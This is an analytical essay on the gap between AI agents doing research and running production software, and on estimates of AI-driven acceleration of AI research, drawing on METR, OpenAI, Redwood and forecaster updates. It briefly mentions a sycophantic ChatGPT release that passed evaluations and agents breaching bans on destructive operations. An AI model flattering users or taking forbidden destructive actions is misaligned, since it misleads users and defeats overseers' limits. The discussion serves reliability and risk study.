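This outage, the worst in the history of Microsoft's business email service, would not appear in a count of AI-linked outages. If an agent had written the July change, the same outage would have looked like strong evidence against AI-written code. The bug also took more than 90 days to do any damage, so Kraishan's study of agents' code, which followed changes for 90 days, would have missed it.

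Published uptime has similar limits as evidence about AI. A company's uptime can fall because its code got worse, its traffic grew too fast or a supplier failed. To separate these causes, the company would have to record in its post-mortems who or what wrote each faulty change, and how many changes from the same source worked.

Microsoft wants to resolve global incidents within an hour, partly by giving engineers more AI agents. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft Declares "Code Red" After Disastrous Outage*, relays a Reuters report that engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats during the outage because the data they needed was scattered across several internal systems. Palcuie thinks AI is best at searching scattered records, so agents could help a lot here if they can reach all those systems. None of the benchmarks test this part of an incident, where many teams work with incomplete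 information.

### Who takes over when the agent is stuck?

If agents handle most incidents, engineers will get less practice. Kalache (2026), who worked in site reliability at LinkedIn, welcomes the new tools but argues in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* that engineers safely learn how a system behaves and fails by handling routine incidents. Automation would leave them only the hardest ones.

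Suppose ten engineers share 100 incidents a year, so each handles ten. If agents resolve 90 of them, each engineer handles an average of one a year, and it will be one that the agents could not resolve. The team's average repair time could fall greatly while its worst outages got longer.

Engineers may also know less about code that an agent wrote. Undo's chief technology officer, Mark Williamson, says an engineer responsible for code that an agent generated in seconds may never understand it as well as someone who wrote it by hand. In Anthropic's essay on AI development, an employee says that on some days everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

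The concern is plausible, but so far it is based on engineers' experience, not measurements. Nobody has compared how well teams handle a difficult incident after a year of working with such agents and after a year of working without them. Large systems were also hard to understand before AI, and an agent that explains its evidence could teach a new engineer faster than searching through old logs.

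Companies can preserve some of the practice by having engineers handle a share of routine incidents themselves, or by running drills on simulated faults like those in the benchmarks. On the Kiro team, an engineer reads the agent's evidence and decides what to do, which keeps people somewhat involved. But an engineer who only approves recommendations gets little practice at investigating, which she'll need to do when the agent has no recommendation.

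## Why does automation stall sooner where failures are costly?

The Kiro team has an engineer approve its agent's recommendations because acting on a wrong one could make an outage worse. When an agent gets a throwaway script wrong, the researcher usually loses an afternoon at most. So an agent with the same success rate at both jobs may be reliable enough to write the script alone but not to change a live service without approval.

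### How often an agent has to be right

Suppose a success is worth $v$ and a failure that nobody catches costs $c$. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, leaving it unsupervised pays on average when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

$$pv > (1-p)c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{v+c}$$

Suppose a successful task gains 1 unit of value. If a failed experiment loses 0.1, the agent has to succeed more than about 9% of the time to do better than break even. If a product failure loses 100, because it takes a service down or exposes users' data, the agent has to succeed more than about 99% of the time. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would be very useful for the experiments, but on the product it would gain 9 and lose 100 over ten tasks, on average.

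The formula leaves out the cost of running the agent, and it compares delegating a task with not doing it. It also uses only averages, so a company that a single failure could ruin should set its threshold above 99%. For experiments, the threshold rises to 80% if a failure, such as a silent bug that makes a researcher abandon a good idea, causes a loss of 4 instead of 0.1.

Two METR researchers have suggested thresholds for real work, though neither measured them. *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* (Becker, 2025) proposes that AI might have to be right 95–99% of the time before developers accept its suggestions without spending much time checking them. Thomas Kwa's January 2026 note for METR puts the requirement at 98% or more for some tasks where reliability is critical and the result is hard to verify. By the formula, 95% is the right threshold if a failure does 19 times as much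 harm as a success does good, and 99% is right if it does 99 times as much.

An automatic check lowers the threshold. If it catches a share $d$ of the failures before they do any harm, only the rest cost $c$, and delegation pays when

$$p > \frac{(1-d)\,c}{v+(1-d)\,c}$$

For the product, a check that catches 90% of failures lowers the threshold from 99% to 91%. Catching 99% lowers it to 50%, and catching 99.9% lowers it to 9%, the same as for the experiment. These figures assume that a caught failure does no harm and that the check never rejects good work. Still, the lower threshold explains how agents could port software as widely used as Bun, which had an unusually thorough test suite.

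### Converting a 50% horizon to 99%

Whether an agent reaches the threshold depends on how long the task is, but time horizons usually refer to a 50% success rate. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of Oxford proposed a simple way to convert them to other rates. He suggests that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task would take a person. This may be because a long task consists of many steps, and failing any one of them fails the task.

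The 50% horizon, $T_{50}$, then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. The chance of completing a task of length $t$, and the horizon at any other success rate $p$, are

$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,t/T_{50}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad T_p = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

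| Success rate | If the 50% horizon is 16 hours | If it is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 12.9 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 6.1 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

The next table combines this model with the delegation thresholds to show how strongly the cost of failure limits automation. It uses the illustrative costs and a 16-hour horizon, and assumes that the value of success and the cost of failure don't change with task length.

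| Task | Success rate needed | Longest task worth delegating |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment, no check | 9% | 55 hours |
| Product, no check | 99% | 14 minutes |
| Product, check catches 90% of failures | 91% | 2.2 hours |
| Product, check catches 99% | 50% | 16 hours |
| Product, check catches 99.9% | 9% | 55 hours |

Without a check, the longest experiment the same agent can be trusted to do alone is about 240 times as long as the longest product task. In this example the quality of the check matters more than the quality of the agent, because doubling the agent's horizon would only extend the unchecked product tasks from 14 minutes to 28.

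### What METR's horizons measure

METR's newest time horizons are much longer than the ones Ord used. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures come from the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues.

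Such estimates have been very imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. The agent had solved some of the hardest tasks, so the test gave little evidence of where its abilities ended. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update includes much longer tasks.

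Even a precise horizon applies only to work like METR's tasks, which are mostly self-contained software problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR timed did not know the code, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work for a new hire. Someone who knows the codebase would be faster. Horizons can be very different in other kinds of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen.

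#### Agents on OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) studies how agents perform in the company's own work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Despite this fast improvement, the 50% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, is roughly three hours or less, far below a working week. Some of the shortfall may come from researchers who stepped in because they changed their minds, not because the agent failed.

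Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs models for users. Serving code therefore seems both to need a higher success rate and to have a lower one. But monitoring doesn't require an agent to write much code, so this isn't a clean comparison of research and production.

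In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Ramez Naam uses the data to estimate horizons at 80% success. He finds that METR-style projections are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The projections are extrapolated from other benchmarks, so these ratios may be far off. But OpenAI's success rates alone show that real research tasks are considerably harder for agents than METR's tasks of the same length.

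#### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

METR publishes time horizons for 50% and 80% success rates but not for 99%. Kwa estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time would fail only about three of them. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be allowed to be broken or have a wrong answer key. If more than 1% were, even a perfect agent would score below 99%, and METR would calculate a horizon of zero.

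Any 99% horizon is therefore an extrapolation, and the result depends on the curve. METR (2026) uses

$$T_p = T_{50}\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls with length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. With those ratios, the formula turns a 16-hour horizon into between 2.5 and 10 minutes at 99% success, compared with Ord's 14.

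The 80% horizons may be too long. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis, estimates that they are overstated roughly tenfold because METR's method ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Converting horizons at a fixed ratio has another problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that between 2 and 30 minutes, the length of a task has almost no effect on how hard it is for AI, so an estimate of 14 minutes is hardly more informative than "under half an hour".

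### Is the risk of failure constant?

Ord's model assumes that agents can't recover from mistakes. But an agent that runs its tests, notices an error and repairs it can survive a bad step, and its risk of failure may fall as it learns how the system works. The original METR paper found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that didn't work. People's success rate also fell more slowly than a constant risk would predict. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours, where a constant risk would predict about 6%.

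OpenAI's figures show the same pattern. Agents succeeded on 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. If tasks in the second group are about twice as long, a constant risk of failure would have lowered the success rate to 21%. By 2026 Ord had changed his mind and concluded that agents' risk of failure probably declines during a task.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the curves alone. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per hour, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Agents then complete 50% of one-hour tasks. They complete 81% of easy two-hour tasks and 1% of hard ones, an average of 41%, whereas Ord's model predicts 25%. The hourly risk of failure seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each task.

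Running the same task several times can help separate these explanations. If each task has its own constant risk, an agent is as likely to succeed in four separate one-hour runs as in one four-hour run with the same risk per hour. The horizon for succeeding four times out of four should then be four times shorter than the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was only about 2.4 times shorter. Taken at face value, this would mean the risk rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view.

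It would also require the first hour of a long task to be as hard as a one-hour task, which may be false. When Zhao asked for twice as many steps in four experiments with two open models, the models became less accurate on the same first steps, partly because the prompt contained longer lists. So the evidence doesn't settle whether the risk rises or falls. Ord's model is still a reasonable rough guide to how quickly horizons shrink as the required success rate rises, but the 14-minute estimate is too rough to plan a release around.

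### Right on average and right every time

An average success rate doesn't show how consistently an agent behaves. If a model answers correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 54% chance of getting 20 answers in a row right. A researcher who asks once will usually be satisfied, but a service that calls the model thousands of times a day will produce errors every day.

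*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably 18 models answer 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers arranged the questions in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When the researchers counted a group only if a model was right consistently, across repeated runs and variants, the five averaged 85.8%. All five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they could answer the questions, but not reliably.

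The exam doesn't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues chose starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had gotten wrong. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Such errors matter less for writing code than for checking what a web page looks like. Each question also takes a single reply, whereas a coding agent may take hundreds of steps and can run tests along the way.

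Agents with the same average success rate can fail in very different ways. METR found that, among tasks close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a company could recognize the first third in advance, it could safely delegate those tasks even where it needs a 99% success rate. It could not safely delegate them to an agent that had a 50% chance of success on every task.

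For this reason, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures consistency and predictability separately from accuracy. An agent that completes a task with probability $p$ gets a consistency score of $(2p-1)^2$, which is 1 if it always or never succeeds and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Predictability includes whether an agent that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. A well-calibrated agent could hand over the tasks it is likely to fail, so a company could use it before its average success rate reaches the threshold.

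### Karpathy's march of nines

Karpathy expects the last few percentage points of reliability to take most of the work. In his interview with Patel, he called progress in reliability a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and each further nine (99%, 99.9%, 99.99%) takes about the same amount of work. *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*, an online discussion of the interview, quotes him as saying that his team got through two or three nines in about five years of work on self-driving cars at Tesla.

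Ord's model leads to a similar pattern. Each additional nine of reliability makes the horizon about ten times shorter, and it takes 3.3 doublings to make that up. If horizons double every seven months, as they did when Ord wrote, each nine takes about two years, close to the pace Karpathy remembers at Tesla. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, each nine would take one year. A product that needs 99.9% reliability would still have to wait almost three years after agents reach 50% on tasks of the same length. Even if each nine takes the same time, AI companies may have to spend more on each successive one.

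Karpathy's argument is strongest when a single component has to do everything right, but engineers rarely build systems that way. They add checks, retries and ways to undo mistakes, so that the system can be more reliable than its parts. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time, a perfect check catches every failure, and each attempt is independent. Allowing up to two retries then adds two nines, raising the success rate to 99.9%.

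Checking along the way is even more effective. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task, then under Ord's model it has a 95.8% chance of completing each of the task's 16 one-hour steps. If a perfect check follows every step and the agent can retry a failed step once, its chance of completing the whole task rises to 97%. With two retries per step, the chance is 99.9%, and on average the agent does only about 4% more work than if every step had succeeded the first time.

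Rollback reduces the damage a failure does. If engineers undo a faulty change while only 1% of users have it, a failure that would have done 100 units of damage may do only 1. The threshold for that failure then falls from 99% to 50%, even if the agent hasn't improved. Production systems usually have more safeguards like this than research code does, so greater potential damage doesn't always mean less automation.

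### When checks, retries and rollback don't help

The arithmetic above assumes that failures are independent, and they often aren't. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of sets of repeated runs had the same outcome every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. If an agent misunderstands a library, it will probably misunderstand it again on the next try. Suppose an agent fails 10% of tasks and half of those failures recur on every retry. Retries then can't raise its success rate above 95%.

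A check can also miss the same errors the agent misses. Retrying makes this worse, because the agent stops at the first attempt that passes, whether or not it is right. If a check catches 90% of failures and the agent succeeds half the time, 91% of the work that passes is correct. On a harder task where the agent succeeds only 10% of the time, that falls to 53% with the same check. A company that gives agents harder tasks therefore also needs better checks, even if the old ones had been good enough before.

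Checks can't catch violations of a requirement that nobody wrote down, which is how the sycophantic version of ChatGPT got through OpenAI's evaluations. If one in ten failures comes from a missing requirement, tests can catch at most 90% of failures, however many the agents write. The success rate needed for the illustrative product is then at least 91%. Experiments can also have missing requirements, but the researcher who asked the question usually reads the answer and can change the request, while in a product a customer may be the first to notice the problem.

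Some actions can't be undone. Rolling back a release restores the old program, but it doesn't undo the exposure of a private conversation to a stranger. Retrying can add to the damage, for example by charging a customer twice when the first payment went through but the confirmation got lost. Such actions have to be checked before they happen. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* accordingly scores whether agents respect limits, such as a ban on destructive operations, separately from whether they complete the task.

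Companies can require a person's approval for deletions, payments and messages to customers, and let agents do the rest unsupervised. But this protects only against actions that someone recognized in advance as irreversible. A change that attaches ratings to the wrong conversations is easy to undo at first, but becomes irreversible once the company deletes the last backup from before the change.

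## What does the gap imply for the pace of AI research?

AI research can speed up a great deal before agents can run production software without help, because most experiments don't have to meet production standards. The best outside estimate is that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had been until October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. Outsiders can't fully check this, since Anthropic has withheld much of the evidence.

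### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR put the equivalent of two or three full-time staff on the work from mid-August to the end of October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

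Anthropic shared more than METR had expected, including scores for unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR did not ask to try those models itself. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said these details could help other developers speed up. That may be true, but readers now have to trust METR on some of the most important steps.

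The evidence METR could publish comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analysis choices, such as different assumptions about the spread of task difficulty, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR says most of them fit the data about equally well.

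The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison with their models misleading.

Most of METR's team concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, though METR said it would not be surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3. Unlike counts of merged code, this measure reflects what the research produced, so an engineer can't inflate it by building dashboards nobody needs. But it covers only tasks with a clear goal and an answer that a grader can check. A model could improve greatly on these and still be poor at choosing research projects or at noticing that a change breaks an unwritten promise to customers.

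#### How much of the speedup comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share.

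A new research idea can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's baseline already includes about a year of reasoning models, so their invention doesn't easily explain a further doubling. A newer idea of similar importance could explain it, and Anthropic would have good reason to redact such an idea.

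Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic said the speedup had not yet reached a factor of 2. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

Anthropic's safety policy treats an AI-driven doubling of progress as a warning threshold, and 1.97 is just below it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

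### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's progress, it must have made the researchers far more than twice as productive. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She notes that models improve both because companies train them with more compute and because researchers find better algorithms, which achieve more with the same compute. AI that helps researchers mainly speeds up the search for better algorithms.

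Suppose algorithms supply a share $s$ of normal progress, and training compute supplies the rest and keeps growing at its old rate. If algorithms improve $r$ times as fast as before, total progress is $sr + (1-s)$ times the old rate. For that to equal 2,

$$r = \frac{1+s}{s}$$

If algorithms supply two-thirds of progress, then of every three units, two come from algorithms and one from training compute. Doubling the total to six while compute still contributes one requires five units from algorithms, 2.5 times the usual two, so $r$ is 2.5. If algorithms supply half of progress, $r$ is 3.

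Researchers' labor is in turn only one input to better algorithms, because they need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses the Cobb-Douglas form that Kwa used for code:

$$r = L^{a}\,C^{\,1-a}$$

Here $L$ is the uplift to labor, $C$ is experiment compute relative to its old trend, and $a$ is the importance of labor. If labor and compute matter equally, $a$ is one half. If compute is also on its old trend, $C$ is 1 and $L$ must be $r^2$, which is 6.25 if algorithms supply two-thirds of progress and 9 if they supply half.

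The answer depends heavily on $a$. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the preferred value is 0.55, but 0.3 and 0.7 are "somewhat plausible". The smaller $a$ is, the more compute matters, and the more productive researchers have to become to double progress:

| Importance of labor ($a$) | Uplift needed if algorithms supply two-thirds of progress | Uplift needed if they supply half |
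|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.55 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 39 |

Cotra isn't sure that AI caused the whole speedup, so she widens the range for $r$ to between 2 and 3, which gives a labor uplift of 4 to 9. She then raises this to perhaps 10 because ideas get harder to find, an adjustment that is her judgment and doesn't follow from the formula. A lab that progresses faster uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each further improvement takes more work. Hiring made up for this at the old pace, but the human workforce grows too slowly to do so at the new one, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to hold the speed constant.

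A tenfold uplift is very high. It would be as if every researcher could think, read and talk ten times faster. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less, because they would have to coordinate and many would do overlapping work.

#### Does a tenfold uplift fit the other evidence?

Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal Slack polls in October, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But they voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

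Estimates from earlier in the year were far lower. Redwood's best guess for the uplift with Mythos Preview was about 1.55, which in its model makes overall progress only 1.18 times as fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. To go from 1.55 to 10, the uplift would have had to grow more than sixfold in about half a year. More likely, the earlier guess was too low, 10 is too high, or both.

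METR's range easily allows for a lower uplift. If algorithms supply two-thirds of progress, labor and compute matter equally, and AI caused all of the speedup, then progress at 1.3 times the old rate requires an uplift of 2.1. Progress at 1.4 times the old rate requires 2.6, close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the spring. Progress at three times the old rate, the upper end of the range, would require 16.

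The table may also explain an earlier disagreement between Anthropic and Redwood. In spring 2026, Anthropic said that doubling progress would take an uplift of about 40x, roughly ten times the 4x its staff estimated they had. Redwood thought 40x was far too high. In Cotra's model, it is about right if algorithms supply half of progress and $a$ is 0.3, so Anthropic may have put much more weight on compute than Redwood did. If Anthropic's figure was right, either the October uplift was enormous or AI did not cause most of the doubling.

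#### More compute for experiments

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute stays on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a sensible company wouldn't keep it there. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute for testing ideas. If AI lets researchers devise and code three times as many experiments, the company has a strong incentive to triple their experiment compute.

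If labor and experiment compute both rise by the same factor, algorithms improve by that factor too, whatever $a$ is. An uplift of 2.5 would then double progress, whereas Cotra's simplest version needs 6.25. With Redwood's exponents, labor would account for 55% of the improvement and compute for 45%. Applying labor's 55% share to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI's labor.

Tadepalli acknowledges that the argument assumes a company can buy extra compute at a constant price. If extra chips get much more expensive, or have to be diverted from training and serving customers, the company would add fewer of them and AI's share would be larger. METR may also have credited AI with the benefit of extra experiment compute, since the compute was only worth buying once AI could write the experiments. The two views would then differ mainly in what counts as AI's contribution. Cotra's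 tenfold uplift would still be too high, because it assumes compute did not rise.

### The part of research that stays human

Cotra's uplift covers everything a researcher does, including the work AI can't do yet. Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster, and the same law applies here. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $k$ times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the uplift is

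$$U = \frac{1}{(1-p) + \dfrac{p}{k}}$$

If people still do a fifth of the work, the uplift can't exceed fivefold, even if AI does the rest instantly. A tenfold uplift is possible only if people do less than a tenth of the work. If they do 5%, AI has to make the other 95% go 19 times as fast to reach tenfold.

Research judgment is the part of the work most likely to stay human, since models still do poorly on tests of it. Suppose judgment took a fifth of researchers' time before AI, and AI now does everything else instantly. The uplift in researchers' productivity is then fivefold. If algorithms supply two-thirds of AI progress, and labor and compute matter equally to algorithmic progress, overall progress is 1.8 times as fast as before. So progress can come close to METR's estimate even if AI contributes nothing to research judgment.

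Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but researchers can change it. When an experiment took two days to code, choosing the best of ten ideas was worth a lot of thought. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and keep what works. Trying all ten replaces some of the judgment, so the uplift can be higher than Amdahl's law predicts.

Testing ten times as many ideas also uses ten times as much compute, and someone still has to read the results. If a useless idea has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, a researcher who tests ten useless ideas has about a 40% chance of at least one false success. Silent bugs can also make good ideas look bad. Another researcher told METR that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" and no longer on code.

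### Does production engineering hold research back?

A lab's researchers can use a new model before the lab has turned it into a finished product. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview while the company had no plans to release it to the public. An internal model has a few thousand users who can put up with crashes, know what the model is for and can ask the people who built it for help. It needs security, but it doesn't need billing, customer support or an interface that works on old phones.

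A lab does not have to automate all its engineering at once. Suppose it employs 300 engineers who write experiments and 700 who build and run its products. If agents took over the work of the 300, research could speed up while the 700 carried on as before. The lab would still have to pay the 700, but no experiment would have to wait for them. This is the main reason to think research can move well ahead of production.

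But production engineering and research coding aren't fully separate. All experiments run on shared research infrastructure, which has to meet many production standards. Suppose a lab's researchers make 100 changes a day to shared code, and one change in a thousand brings down the cluster for two hours. The cluster then goes down about once every ten days. If agents make 1,000 changes a day with the same failure rate, it goes down about once a day and is unavailable 8% of the time. Running more experiments therefore requires either more reliable changes or better isolation between experiments.

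Some of this infrastructure is nearly the same as a product. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from a huge number of its own attempted answers, and labs generate these with much the same kind of software they use to serve customers. Writing this software was one of the areas where OpenAI's agents did badly, and they completed only a quarter of the tasks that involved it. People can still write it, so research doesn't stop, but AI has the same weaknesses in this part of research engineering as in production engineering.

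#### Revenue and chips

Revenue from products also funds research. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a cycle in which better models bring in more revenue, which buys more compute for the next models. Epoch AI finds that fast growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world's total compute has grown. If customers left because a service kept failing, AI companies would have less money for experiments.

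Disappointing sales could have a large but slow effect on AI research. Kwa estimates that compute triples each year, which at Redwood's exponents would multiply research input by $3^{0.45}$, or about 1.64, even if researchers got no faster. If weak sales meant that compute only doubled, the factor would be 1.37, and researchers would have to become about 39% more productive to make up the difference. This serious loss would build up over a year, and a company with cash reserves could delay it.

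Products and research also compete for the same chips. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, says the company can move its chips between developing models, speeding up its own staff and serving customers, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. When demand jumps, the company has to serve customers less well, buy chips in a hurry or take chips from research.

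Good production engineering can therefore speed up research directly. Suppose half of a lab's chips serve customers and the other half run experiments. If engineers cut the number of chips needed to serve those customers by a fifth, they free a tenth of the lab's total. Moving those chips to experiments gives them 20% more compute, which makes algorithms improve about 8% faster, using Redwood's exponents. The same engineers might achieve more by working on experiments instead.

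Production engineering probably slows AI research somewhat, through its effects on money, chips, staff and shared systems. It would become a strict limit only if a lab couldn't keep enough engineers to run its products while AI sped up research, and nothing suggests labs are close to that. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR considered production work.

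### Which engineers does an "Automated Coder" replace?

Forecasts of automated research often start with coding. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

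This milestone is easier to reach than replacing engineers without losing output. Suppose a lab's engineers could produce 1 unit of software a month without AI, the AI could produce 2 without engineers, and together they produce 20. The lab would rather lose its engineers than the AI, so the AI has passed the milestone, but firing the engineers would still cut output by 90%.

The definition doesn't distinguish between engineers who write code for experiments and those who keep products running. At a company like Anthropic or OpenAI, firing all the software engineers would mean firing the people who respond to alarms at night. A lab with no customers might make the trade years before one with millions, even if both used the same AI.

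The distinction matters because Lifland and his colleagues base their forecast on how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They extrapolate this uplift until it is high enough for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2x and the level for an Automated Coder at 20x, and assumed that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles every five months. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this simple method gives May 2028.

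Now suppose research engineers reach 20x while product engineers are only at 3x, and each group did half of the work before AI. For the same mix of work, Amdahl's law gives

$$\frac{1}{\frac{0.5}{20} + \frac{0.5}{3}} \approx 5.2$$

The company as a whole would be far from the milestone, although its research engineers had already reached it.

How much later product engineers would reach 20x depends mainly on how fast their uplift grows. If it started at 1.3x instead of 2x but grew just as fast, they would reach 20x only about nine months later, in early 2029. If it also took ten months to double instead of five, they would need until mid-2031. Nobody has published separate growth rates for the two groups, so even a careful forecast of an Automated Coder is little help in predicting when AI will be able to run a product.

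### The forecasts of August and November 2026

In August the three forecasters disagreed by more than two years about when an Automated Coder would arrive, assuming that companies moved as fast as they could:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
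| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

METR's assessment led Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues to change their forecasts. In the project's November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, Kokotajlo expected it soonest, and he gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

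They calculate that METR's figures imply AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. In August, even Kokotajlo's model put the chance of reaching that level by November below 4%. Several simple extrapolations now point to similar dates. Continuing the recent rate of progress gives the second half of 2027, as does extending Anthropic's data on which research tasks it has automated. Extending the staff's reports of their own uplift gives mid-2028.

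The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Those tasks would have to include running production software. They therefore think it quite possible that the gap between research and production will close within months of AI taking over research, presumably because automated researchers would quickly build models that are better at everything.

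#### Why progress could be slower

The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them depend on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic. If the true acceleration is near 1.3, several of the extrapolated dates shift later together. The forecasters wrote the update quickly, warn that it may contain errors, and have not worked out why their earlier model was so far off. Since that model gave such a low probability to what happened, its predictions about what comes next may also be wrong.

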